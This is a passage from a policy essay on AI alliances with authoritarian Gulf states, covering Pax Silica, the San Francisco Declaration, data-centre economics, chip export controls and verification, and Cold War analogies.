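The administration created Pax Silica, a group for its technology partners, in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories of its declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. They aimed to make AI supply chains more secure, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres.

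Helberg, the official in charge of Pax Silica, describes it as a "coalition of capabilities" in which each country's companies and industrial strengths determine membership (Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement*, 2026). Qatar signed on 12 January 2026, and the UAE was due to sign on 15 January. Helberg spoke of having welcomed both countries in a speech about two weeks later, which the Hudson Institute published. He also said that joining marked the two monarchies' move from security built on hydrocarbons to "silicon statecraft" (eWeek's *Qatar, UAE Join US Tech Supply Chain Initiative*).

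Pax Silica selects members for their capability, so regime type neither qualifies nor disqualifies them. NATO's founders wrote democracy into their treaty's preamble but still admitted Salazar's Portugal, which left them open to accusations of hypocrisy. Pax Silica is less open to them because it makes weaker claims about democracy. Its members without competitive politics include Singapore and Kazakhstan as well as Qatar and the UAE. Singapore still has the same governing party as in CoCom's day, and Kazakhstan, which joined in June 2026, has never held a national election that international monitors judged free and fair.

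Membership of Pax Silica probably depended on relations with the Trump administration as well as on industrial capability. Kazakhstan was admitted while Canada, which has hydroelectric power, minerals and leading AI researchers, was left out, and this is hard to explain by industrial strength alone. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the initiative but reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States, and inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

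The group grew quickly at a summit in Washington in June 2026. The European Union joined, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the move as a way to improve coordination among trusted partners. France, a prominent sceptic, called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), an article in Chinese state media. The same article gives Helberg's total of 24 members. Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, while ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. The totals probably differ because not all of them include the European Union and Taiwan.

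A larger group of 35 signed a separate statement on AI opportunity at the same summit. Its signatories favour pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Signing it did not make a country a member of Pax Silica. Ten governments then signed a third document, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026.

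| Document | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | From December 2025 | 7 at first; 24 by June 2026, by Helberg's count | Securing supply chains for AI |
| AI opportunity statement | June 2026 | 35 | Wider access to AI and growth-friendly rules |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure |

### The San Francisco Declaration

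The November signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. They agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security, and that sensitive technology and critical infrastructure need joint protection. Sensitive technology covers goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms.

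The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of national laws against undue access to these assets. They proposed five working groups: two on security, one on supply chains, and two on policies for innovation and AI adoption. The text's passages on economic coercion and "non-market" practices are plainly about China, although it does not mention the country. China's foreign ministry responded that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles around it.

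The declaration gave its signatories shared terms but few obligations. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report based partly on the Financial Times, points out that the ten governments have no binding system of export restrictions and no common list of controlled technology like the one CoCom's members had. The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

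Pax Silica therefore gives an authoritarian member recognition and a part in the discussions, but the chips come through separate licences that Washington controls. Saudi Arabia appears to have secured a licence without ever joining. It did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, and it was not among the 21 members named in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), though that list was slightly incomplete. It has its own AI partnership with Washington, and Humain's licence was the same size as G42's. Its position is rather like that of Franco, who also dealt directly with the Americans while staying outside NATO.

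### What a data centre in the UAE is worth

The Gulf monarchies offer money, energy and speed. By early 2026 Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had committed roughly $2.5 trillion to technology investments linked to the United States, according to CSIS, and were aiming for 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity. Commitments this large may not be fully carried out, so the best evidence on what the Gulf adds is the model of a 100-megawatt data centre that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built for the Carnegie Endowment.

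The model covers twelve years of the data centre's life and includes construction, chips, electricity, staff, taxes and revenue. Reaching first operation takes 22 months in the UAE, 34 in Britain and 40 in South Korea. Australia, Canada, Finland, France and India mostly take between two and three years. These times start at project approval, so they exclude the earlier work of getting permission to use the land.

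Before the war, the UAE's modelled lifetime return was about 3.5 per cent higher than that of the United States. On a centre worth roughly $10 billion, that is about $350 million. This is a good reason for a company to build in Abu Dhabi, but a small advantage on which to base a strategic partnership. The United States would overtake the UAE if its typical project took nine months less. A 5 per cent rise in revenue would add 8.5 per cent to a centre's value, more than twice the Emirati advantage.

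The case for building in the UAE is stronger if American construction slows. A one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth in the model's ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, and local opposition to data centres is growing in several states. But three of those four countries are democracies. The model also measures what an investor would earn, which is little guide to how many such centres a country could support. Gulf power grids are small, and a 100-megawatt centre is no longer big enough to train the most advanced models.

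Hosting data centres also gives a government some power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the host can tax and inspect them, and can require foreign companies to take local partners or store data locally. They compare a large host's potential influence to an oil exporter's, because even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power would matter if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. Salazar had similar influence over the United States because he controlled its access to one airfield.

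### Iranian drones and the cost of alignment

War between the United States and Iran broke out at the end of February 2026. In March, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted banking and payments, and AWS advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Iran published a list of 29 technology sites in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel that it regarded as legitimate targets, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia facilities. It also threatened Stargate UAE.

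The model includes two scenarios for the war's effect on the UAE. In the milder one, construction takes six months longer, building costs other than computer equipment rise by 10 per cent, and war insurance costs 0.5 per cent of the investment each year. The UAE's returns then fall 1.7 per cent below those of the United States. In the scenario with a longer war, construction takes an extra year, building costs rise by 20 per cent, and insurance costs 1 per cent a year, which puts the UAE's returns 7.8 per cent below those of the United States.

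Delay seems to account for only about half the damage in either scenario, if a lost year costs as much in the UAE as in the United States. Insurance probably accounts for most of the rest. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. Emirati officials can get a utility to work faster, but they have little influence over what London underwriters charge to insure against drone strikes.

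CSIS also reports that unnamed advisers in Gulf governments and royal courts are asking whether alignment with Washington made them safer or made them targets. Their governments did not start the war, and Washington did not meaningfully consult them before it began. According to CSIS, the AWS infrastructure that ran Gulf banks and public services was also processing targeting data for American forces. Portugal suffered an Arab oil embargo for its part in the 1973 airlift, but Nixon had at least asked Caetano for the use of Lajes. If CSIS is right, nobody asked the Gulf rulers whether their data centres could be used in an American war effort.

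The complaint is reasonable, but the evidence is mixed on whether a more distant relationship would have protected them. CSIS argues that Iran attacked the UAE hardest because it had made peace with Israel and worked closely with Israeli intelligence, while Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait hedged and suffered less. But Iran also hit Qatar's main gas complex, and Goldman Sachs projected that a long war could shrink the Qatari and Kuwaiti economies by as much as 14 per cent, against about 5 per cent for the UAE. These projected losses partly reflect each country's dependence on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. American bases had also made the region a likely target long before anyone built AI data centres there.

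So far the anger has not led Gulf governments to break with Washington. CSIS expects them to seek more autonomy without redirecting their technology investments. The Canadian firm Brookfield has confirmed a $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's state investment fund. Qatar and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration eight months after the strikes. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes the signing as deepening their cooperation with Washington.

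### Spreading American technology

The Trump administration's main concern is whose technology the Gulf will use. Officials argue that rich states will buy AI from someone, and that if Washington refuses to sell, they will buy from Huawei. They also argue that a country that builds on American chips, cloud services and models will find it expensive to switch later. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 therefore made exporting complete American AI systems to allies and partners a policy goal.

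The argument is sound about the long run, since telecoms networks have shown how hard it is to remove an established supplier, but it is weaker as a reason to hurry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's output of AI chips was only 1 to 4 per cent of America's in 2025 and would be 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. With so few chips and a large home market short of them, China could hardly have replaced Nvidia in the Gulf. Washington could therefore have asked for more in return without much risk of losing the sale.

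The Action Plan invokes the Cold War by comparing AI to the space race. That comparison presents AI as a contest that the faster side wins, and it has no bearing on what the United States owed its allied dictatorships or should have asked of them.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that the United States should work with the Gulf but want most data centres built elsewhere. They cite the dangers of war, Chinese influence and surveillance. They also argue that data centres in the Gulf cannot meet European or Asian laws that require some data to be stored locally, and are too far from customers in East Asia and Oceania for services that need an instant response. They warn that if the United States neglects other democracies, those countries will make their own arrangements. France and the UAE are already planning a joint data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion.

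The paper calls the proposed coalition the "free world", a term American officials once used for a bloc that included Salazar and Chiang. The paper uses it more honestly, applying it to democracies and treating the Gulf states as useful partners outside that group. Unlike American officials in the Cold War, the coalition would trade with authoritarian regimes without presenting them as members of the same political community.

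### Conditions for joining

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei objects to treating AI as a trade issue. He thinks AI will become the dominant source of military and economic power, and that spreading American technology as widely as possible is the wrong goal. He wants a coalition that begins with democracies and then admits countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Members would share chips, coordinate safety rules and help defend one another. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it, such as limits on mass surveillance and on the domestic use of autonomous weapons.

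Amodei's proposal does not clearly require later entrants to hold free elections. A monarchy could in principle qualify by restraining its security services, and Amodei says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The proposal is therefore less exclusive than the phrase "coalition of democracies" suggests. The standard is also harder to check, because outsiders can observe an election more easily than they can find out how a state uses its surveillance data.

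Amodei's plan depends on governments valuing membership enough to change their conduct to get it. The European Community had that kind of influence over Greece, Spain and Portugal after their dictatorships fell. It is less clear what would make the UAE accept limits on surveillance, since it has already obtained licences for American chips and a place in Pax Silica without such limits. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which is building in Abu Dhabi, and in 2025 it accepted investment from Qatar's state fund. Taking a minority investor's money while refusing to put the most powerful computers under that investor's jurisdiction is defensible but awkward.

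Amodei's historical comparison is with nuclear weapons, and Jordan Ryan uses it against him in an essay for the Toda Peace Institute. Ryan argues that the nuclear age produced alliances but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency, both designed for rivals as well as friends. A closed coalition would struggle with verification, because it could not inspect the countries it left out, and with legitimacy, because those countries would have had no part in writing the rules. Ryan would start with a United Nations process on verifying the most advanced AI and give the states most exposed to biological and cyber attack a central role in setting standards.

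Ryan concedes that verification is difficult and mentions that talks on biological weapons inspections failed in 2001. The nuclear record also offers less support for universal institutions than the essay suggests. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, the same month it signed the contract for a French reprocessing plant. The treaty gave Washington a standard to appeal to, but stopping the plant took pressure from the United States, Canada and France. Ryan's objection is strongest for dangers such as engineered pathogens, where an accident in an excluded country would harm everyone. It is weaker on where to put the largest data centres, which a government can decide with a few partners while negotiating more widely about safety.

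### Surveillance and the people who live under these regimes

Human rights organisations start with how the partner governments treat their own citizens. Emirati authorities arrested the activist Ahmed Mansoor in 2017, after someone had tried to break into his phone with commercial spyware, and in July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life imprisonment in a mass trial of government critics. Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018. In 2023 Human Rights Watch and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend plans for a cloud data centre in Saudi Arabia until the company could show how it would keep the government from using the centre to commit abuses. The groups based their case on Saudi law and prosecutions, without relying on a Cold War precedent.

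Defenders of the deals can answer that American companies would operate most of the chips planned for the UAE, and that both governments already had surveillance tools before they had GB300 chips. The first point is stronger, because an American operator can refuse a customer and Washington can punish one that does not. But the operator also has to obey local law, and G42 and Humain would control tens of thousands of chips themselves. Neither the San Francisco Declaration nor the announced conditions of the chip deals address surveillance of the partners' own citizens. The security conditions officials have described are about keeping the technology away from China.

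Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that, in the longer term, advanced AI could weaken two constraints that authoritarian rulers have usually faced. Economic growth requires skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and an effective army may turn against the ruler. Both constraints helped to hold Chun back in South Korea in June 1987. AI could replace some of the workers and soldiers and make the rest easier to monitor.

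## Which lessons carry over from bases and arms to chips and models

The fifth premise of the argument from precedent is that AI coalitions resemble the Cold War bloc in the respects that matter. Testing this premise requires deciding which respects matter.

### How to judge a historical analogy

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, two Harvard scholars, set out the best-known method in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials first separate what they know about their situation from what is unclear and what they presume (Donato, *A Framework for Foresight*, 2024). When someone brings up a past case, officials list its similarities to the present one and its differences from it. May thought they should keep discussing the case until they had at least three of each. They then ask what the similarities and differences imply (*The use of history for business decision makers*, 2011).

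Listing differences between two cases is easy, so the most important question is whether the differences change the conclusion. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines how President Johnson's advisers decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned that the United States could repeat France's defeat there in 1954. McGeorge Bundy replied with a memorandum listing differences between the two situations. Many were real, since the United States was far richer and stronger than France had been. But they didn't change Ball's conclusion, because the Vietnamese communists could still outlast a foreign army.

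The political scientist Alexander George warns that drawing lessons from a single case is dangerous. The Cold War bloc offers several cases, and each feature of AI should be compared with the one that provides the hardest test.

Now, as in the Cold War, Washington wants something on foreign soil, supplies technology that its partner cannot make, and competes with a rival that would like to take its place. The partner's ruler may fall, and the successor may be hostile. Six features of chips and models could still undermine the comparison.

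### Whether the coalition could build elsewhere

The Azores were useful because of their position in the Atlantic, whereas a data centre can go almost anywhere with enough power and a good network connection. Computing equipment makes up about 80 per cent of the cost of building one, according to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and this equipment costs much the same everywhere. A company that loses confidence in a host country can send its next shipment of equipment to another, though it may have to wait two or three years for the new site.

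This weakens the second premise, that the partner supplies something the coalition could not otherwise get. But McNamara found in 1963 that a large airlift in a crisis would need Lajes, even though routine flights would not. Similarly, when a data centre fails, its owner can move the work over the network to other centres within hours, but only if they have spare chips.

A coalition can avoid the Azores problem by limiting how much it builds in any one country. It could absorb the loss of one 100-megawatt data centre, but replacing the whole planned Abu Dhabi campus would take years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres will draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, and the campus would account for up to 5 per cent of that.

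### What a cut in supply would do

Iran flew its F-14s for decades after the United States stopped supplying parts. Operators replace AI servers every three to six years, which suggests that a cut in supply would hurt much sooner, though that depends on why they replace them.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, a country that lost its supplier today would still have about 98 per cent of its chips working in four years. Older chips may fail more often, but operators replace chips mainly because new ones do more work for the same money and electricity.

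A partner under a chip embargo could therefore keep using the chips it had, but would fall behind. That would be serious for a country that wanted to train leading models or sell computing to foreign customers, but would matter much less to a security service running face recognition, which older chips can handle. American leverage is strongest over a partner's commercial ambitions and weakest over repression, as it was in South Korea and Taiwan. Models go out of date faster than chips, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a model running in a local data centre falls behind without access to its provider.

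Leverage also depends on what the supplier has to do to use it. Until July 2026, exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to the UAE, so Washington could apply pressure just by delaying the next licence. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department ended this requirement on 10 July for the Emirati government and approved companies. These companies include G42, its cloud business Core42, and American firms operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI. Ata's *Major US boost for UAE* reports that the UAE was the first Arab state to receive this export status, known as A:5.

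The department cited the UAE's help against Iran, including in the war that began in February, as well as its trade with the United States and its investments there. Core42 argues that the new status will strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Washington can still change the rule or withdraw a company's approval, but it would now have to act openly against a partner that had just helped it in a war. Before, it could simply let an application wait. This is a milder version of what Nixon did for the Shah in 1972, because the United States still decides which companies qualify.

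### Models that a thief can copy

Unlike the runway at Lajes, a trained model can be stolen, and cutting off supplies afterwards would not get it back. The closest Cold War parallels are the secrets of the Phoenix missile in Iran and the propeller software that Kongsberg sold to the Soviet Union. Model weights are even easier to take because they are just a large file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in less than two and a half hours.

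Keeping models out of authoritarian countries would not prevent theft, because hackers can also attack a data centre in Texas. But a government that hosts a data centre can also send people into the building and pressure local staff. Some recent Nvidia chips can encrypt a model on its way into the processor and stop the server's owner from reading it there. In October 2025, however, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which defeats this kind of protection if the attacker has physical access to the server.

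The safest policy is to keep the most valuable weights out of such places and run less sensitive models there, though this gives up part of the reason for building abroad. A thief needs many chips to run a stolen model for many users, so export controls on chips limit the value of the theft. Hosting a data centre is comparable to hosting a Cold War base, but storing weights is comparable to CoCom's technology controls, which needed much more trust.

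### What technical controls can prevent

The United States had no way to find or disable an F-14 remotely. It could do more with chips, though the available methods serve different purposes.

Location verification measures how quickly a chip replies to a message. Each advanced chip holds a unique secret key. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip uses its key to prove its identity in the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Abu Dhabi within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres. A reply from the nearest part of China, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, would take about 25 milliseconds.

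Measurements from several servers can narrow the position further, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the method relatively imprecise. This technique can distinguish the UAE from China, but probably not two neighboring buildings in Abu Dhabi.

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100. Smugglers can easily delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look further away. To make it look closer, they would need a faster connection than the verifiers had allowed for, or control of a landmark server. The method also cannot detect smuggling before the chips are installed, because they cannot reply until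 then.

Inspectors can visit instead, but they can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. As another check, Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy or consulate.

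In late 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on exported chips. The version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods and gives the department up to a year to impose one. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill describes inspections only as "periodic", which could give smugglers time to prepare. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

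Finding a smuggled chip does not stop it from working. Engineers could design chips that do not run outside approved locations, but the draft bill avoids requiring a kill switch, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A chip's location also does not show what it is being used for. A processor in Abu Dhabi could pass every location check while analysing dissidents' phone calls.

An American cloud company can do more about misuse, because it can refuse customers and close accounts from abroad, but it cannot stop the host government from seizing the building. The UAE has proposed its own assurance platform, meant to reassure suppliers about how operators use technology in the country. Its value would depend on whether outsiders could check its records against the machines and find any machines the records left out. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated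 on known facilities and missed the country's secret weapons programme.

These controls give the United States a better view of chips than it had of the Shah's arsenal. But it knew a good deal about Iran's weapons and Taiwan's reactor, and the outcome in each case depended on whether officials were willing to act on what they knew.

### Whether AI closes the route to democracy

Defenders of the Cold War alliances point out that Portugal, Spain, Greece, South Korea and Taiwan all became democracies. AI could make such transitions rarer if, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn, it leaves rulers less dependent on workers and soldiers. They add that many authoritarian regimes already spend as much on domestic security as on external defence, and that AI would let them control more people for the same money.

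*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, found that local authorities in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The study covers protest in one country with an unusually capable state, so it doesn't show that AI generally keeps regimes in power.

AI surveillance would have affected some Cold War transitions more than others. It might have exposed the Portuguese officers planning the 1974 coup, or let Chun arrest protest organisers in 1987 before the crowds grew. It could not have prevented Franco's death or saved the Greek colonels after their failure in Cyprus. In the Gulf, as in Iran, oil revenue already made a democratic transition less likely. AI may therefore add less harm there than in a country like South Korea in the 1980s, whose economy depended on its workers.

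Better surveillance could also make a partner more reliable by keeping its ruler in power. A patron concerned only with chips might welcome that, which is a good reason not to judge partners by reliability alone. The patron might also overestimate the partner's reliability. If AI surveillance led people to hide their opinions, it could mislead the ruler and his allies, as fear of SAVAK did in Iran.

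Since the Cold War evidence that inclusion brought democracy was already weak, defenders of an AI partnership shouldn't count on it as a benefit.

### What the rival can offer

Iran and Turkey did some business with Moscow, but the anticommunist rulers in the American bloc could not safely change sides. As Brands points out, Gulf rulers have less to fear from China. They also already buy a great deal from it, so they can more credibly threaten to change suppliers.

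China, however, has far fewer AI chips to sell than the Soviet Union had weapons. Models are easier to replace than chips, because Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish model weights that anyone can download. A partner that lost access to American models could run Chinese ones on the American chips it already had. Washington's leverage therefore comes mainly from chips, and it may not last. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014 and announced up to $47.5 billion more in 2024.

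Park gave way over the reprocessing plant only when he was about to lose his French supplier. If Gulf governments behave similarly, July 2026 was a poor time for the United States to relax its rules for the UAE, because China had few chips to export as an alternative. The administration expects early sales to make customers dependent on American technology, but downloadable Chinese models make part of switching suppliers easier.

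Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change a presumption. Here, that evidence would be large deliveries of competitive Chinese chips to the Gulf, which would show that refusing a sale had begun to carry a real risk of losing the customer, unlike in 2025.

### How much risk cancels the advantage

In the Carnegie model, a data centre in the UAE is worth about 3.5 per cent more over its lifetime than one in the United States, before accounting for the risk of war. Even a small risk could erase that advantage.

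Suppose the foreign site is worth 3.5 per cent more than the American site but has an additional chance *p* of becoming a total loss. The two sites are equally attractive when (1 − *p*) × 1.035 = 1, which makes *p* about 3.4 per cent if the loss happens at the start. If the site instead earned its value evenly over twelve years and the danger was the same each year, the break-even risk would be about 0.6 per cent a year.

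The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. All the added costs and benefits in the table are invented for illustration and measured relative to the value of the American site.

| Assumption | Chance of loss that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|
| Total loss | 3.4% |
| Loss of half the foreign site's value | 6.8% |
| Loss of a quarter of its value | 13.5% |
| Total loss, plus unrecovered building and equipment costs of 0.4 | 2.4% |
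| Total loss, plus a public cost of 1 | 1.7% |
| Total loss, plus a public cost of 10 | 0.3% |
| Total loss, but a public benefit of 0.1 if the site survives | 11.9% |
| Total loss, with the American site delayed by a year | 8.7% |

The row with unrecovered costs is more realistic than the first, because a company whose data centre burns down has already paid for it. Insurance can replace this uncertain loss with a regular payment. Suppose the site costs 0.4 to build and equip, and future payments are discounted at 6 per cent a year, roughly the Carnegie model's rate. An annual premium of about 1 per cent of that cost would then cancel the whole advantage over twelve years. The reported wartime price of $5 million for $100 million of cover was about five times that rate, if it applied for a full year. Insurance also pays only money, so it does not replace the computing power the coalition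 loses during rebuilding.

The public costs are those that investors do not bear, such as the theft of a model or the failure of a service that the armed forces rely on. If these costs came to ten times the value of the site, a risk of about one in 300 would cancel the advantage. If hosting the site had the public benefit of keeping a partner from building its AI industry around China, the coalition could accept considerably more risk.

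A year's delay in the United States would also make the UAE look better, but Finland, Canada and India would then overtake the United States too. The UAE's advantage over the best democratic alternative would therefore be smaller than the last row implies.

Nobody knows the true probabilities or public costs, and the Carnegie estimates are tentative. But an advantage of 3.5 per cent is small enough for plausible public costs or benefits to outweigh it. Governments therefore cannot leave the choice of host to companies, which have no reason to consider those public costs and benefits.

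### Four forms of inclusion

A coalition can include an authoritarian partner without offering it everything. The main options resemble arrangements the United States used during the Cold War.

| Form | What the partner receives | Closest historical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full membership | A seat and a say over shared rules | Portugal, Greece and Turkey in NATO and CoCom |
| Conditional access | Easier purchases in return for agreed controls | Singapore and South Korea under section 5(k) |
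| Hosting only | Payment or investment for a site that foreigners operate | American bases in Spain; CIA listening posts in Iran |
| Supply under licence | Equipment of its own, with each sale needing approval | Iran's arms purchases before 1972; Taiwan's after 1979 |

The case for full membership is the weakest. NATO's best reason for accepting the drawbacks that Greece exposed was the forces that members contributed, such as Turkey's large army. A data-centre host contributes land, electricity and money, which a coalition can obtain under a lease or a contract. Pax Silica avoids the worst of these drawbacks because it has few binding rules for a member to obstruct. That would change if it adopted common export controls by consensus, as the Wassenaar Arrangement does, where Russia can block new controls.

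Conditional access gives the partner a reason to improve its controls if the benefits come in stages, as they did for Singapore and South Korea. Conditions are most likely to succeed when they govern what the partner does with foreign technology, like the limits on plutonium that South Korea and Taiwan accepted. Amodei's plan would require less democratic members to limit surveillance, a kind of change that Cold War pressure seldom achieved.

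Under a hosting arrangement, the coalition commits less, as the United States did in Spain. But the agreement can still expire, the host can make demands, and access can end suddenly, so the coalition needs spare capacity elsewhere. A data centre is also harder to close than a listening post if the partner's banks and ministries come to rely on it, because closing it would hurt the people the coalition wanted to keep as friends.

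Licensing each sale preserves the most leverage if the supplier is willing to refuse. Taiwan stayed open to American pressure even without a defence treaty. Nixon, however, gave up the limits on the Shah's purchases. The partner owns the equipment once it arrives, so the supplier's key decision is how much to approve before the next review.

The UAE now combines several of these arrangements. Microsoft operates its own chips there, while G42 can buy chips without individual licences. If relations broke down, Microsoft could shut down its services from abroad, though it might lose the buildings and equipment. G42 would keep its chips, and most of them would probably still work several years later.
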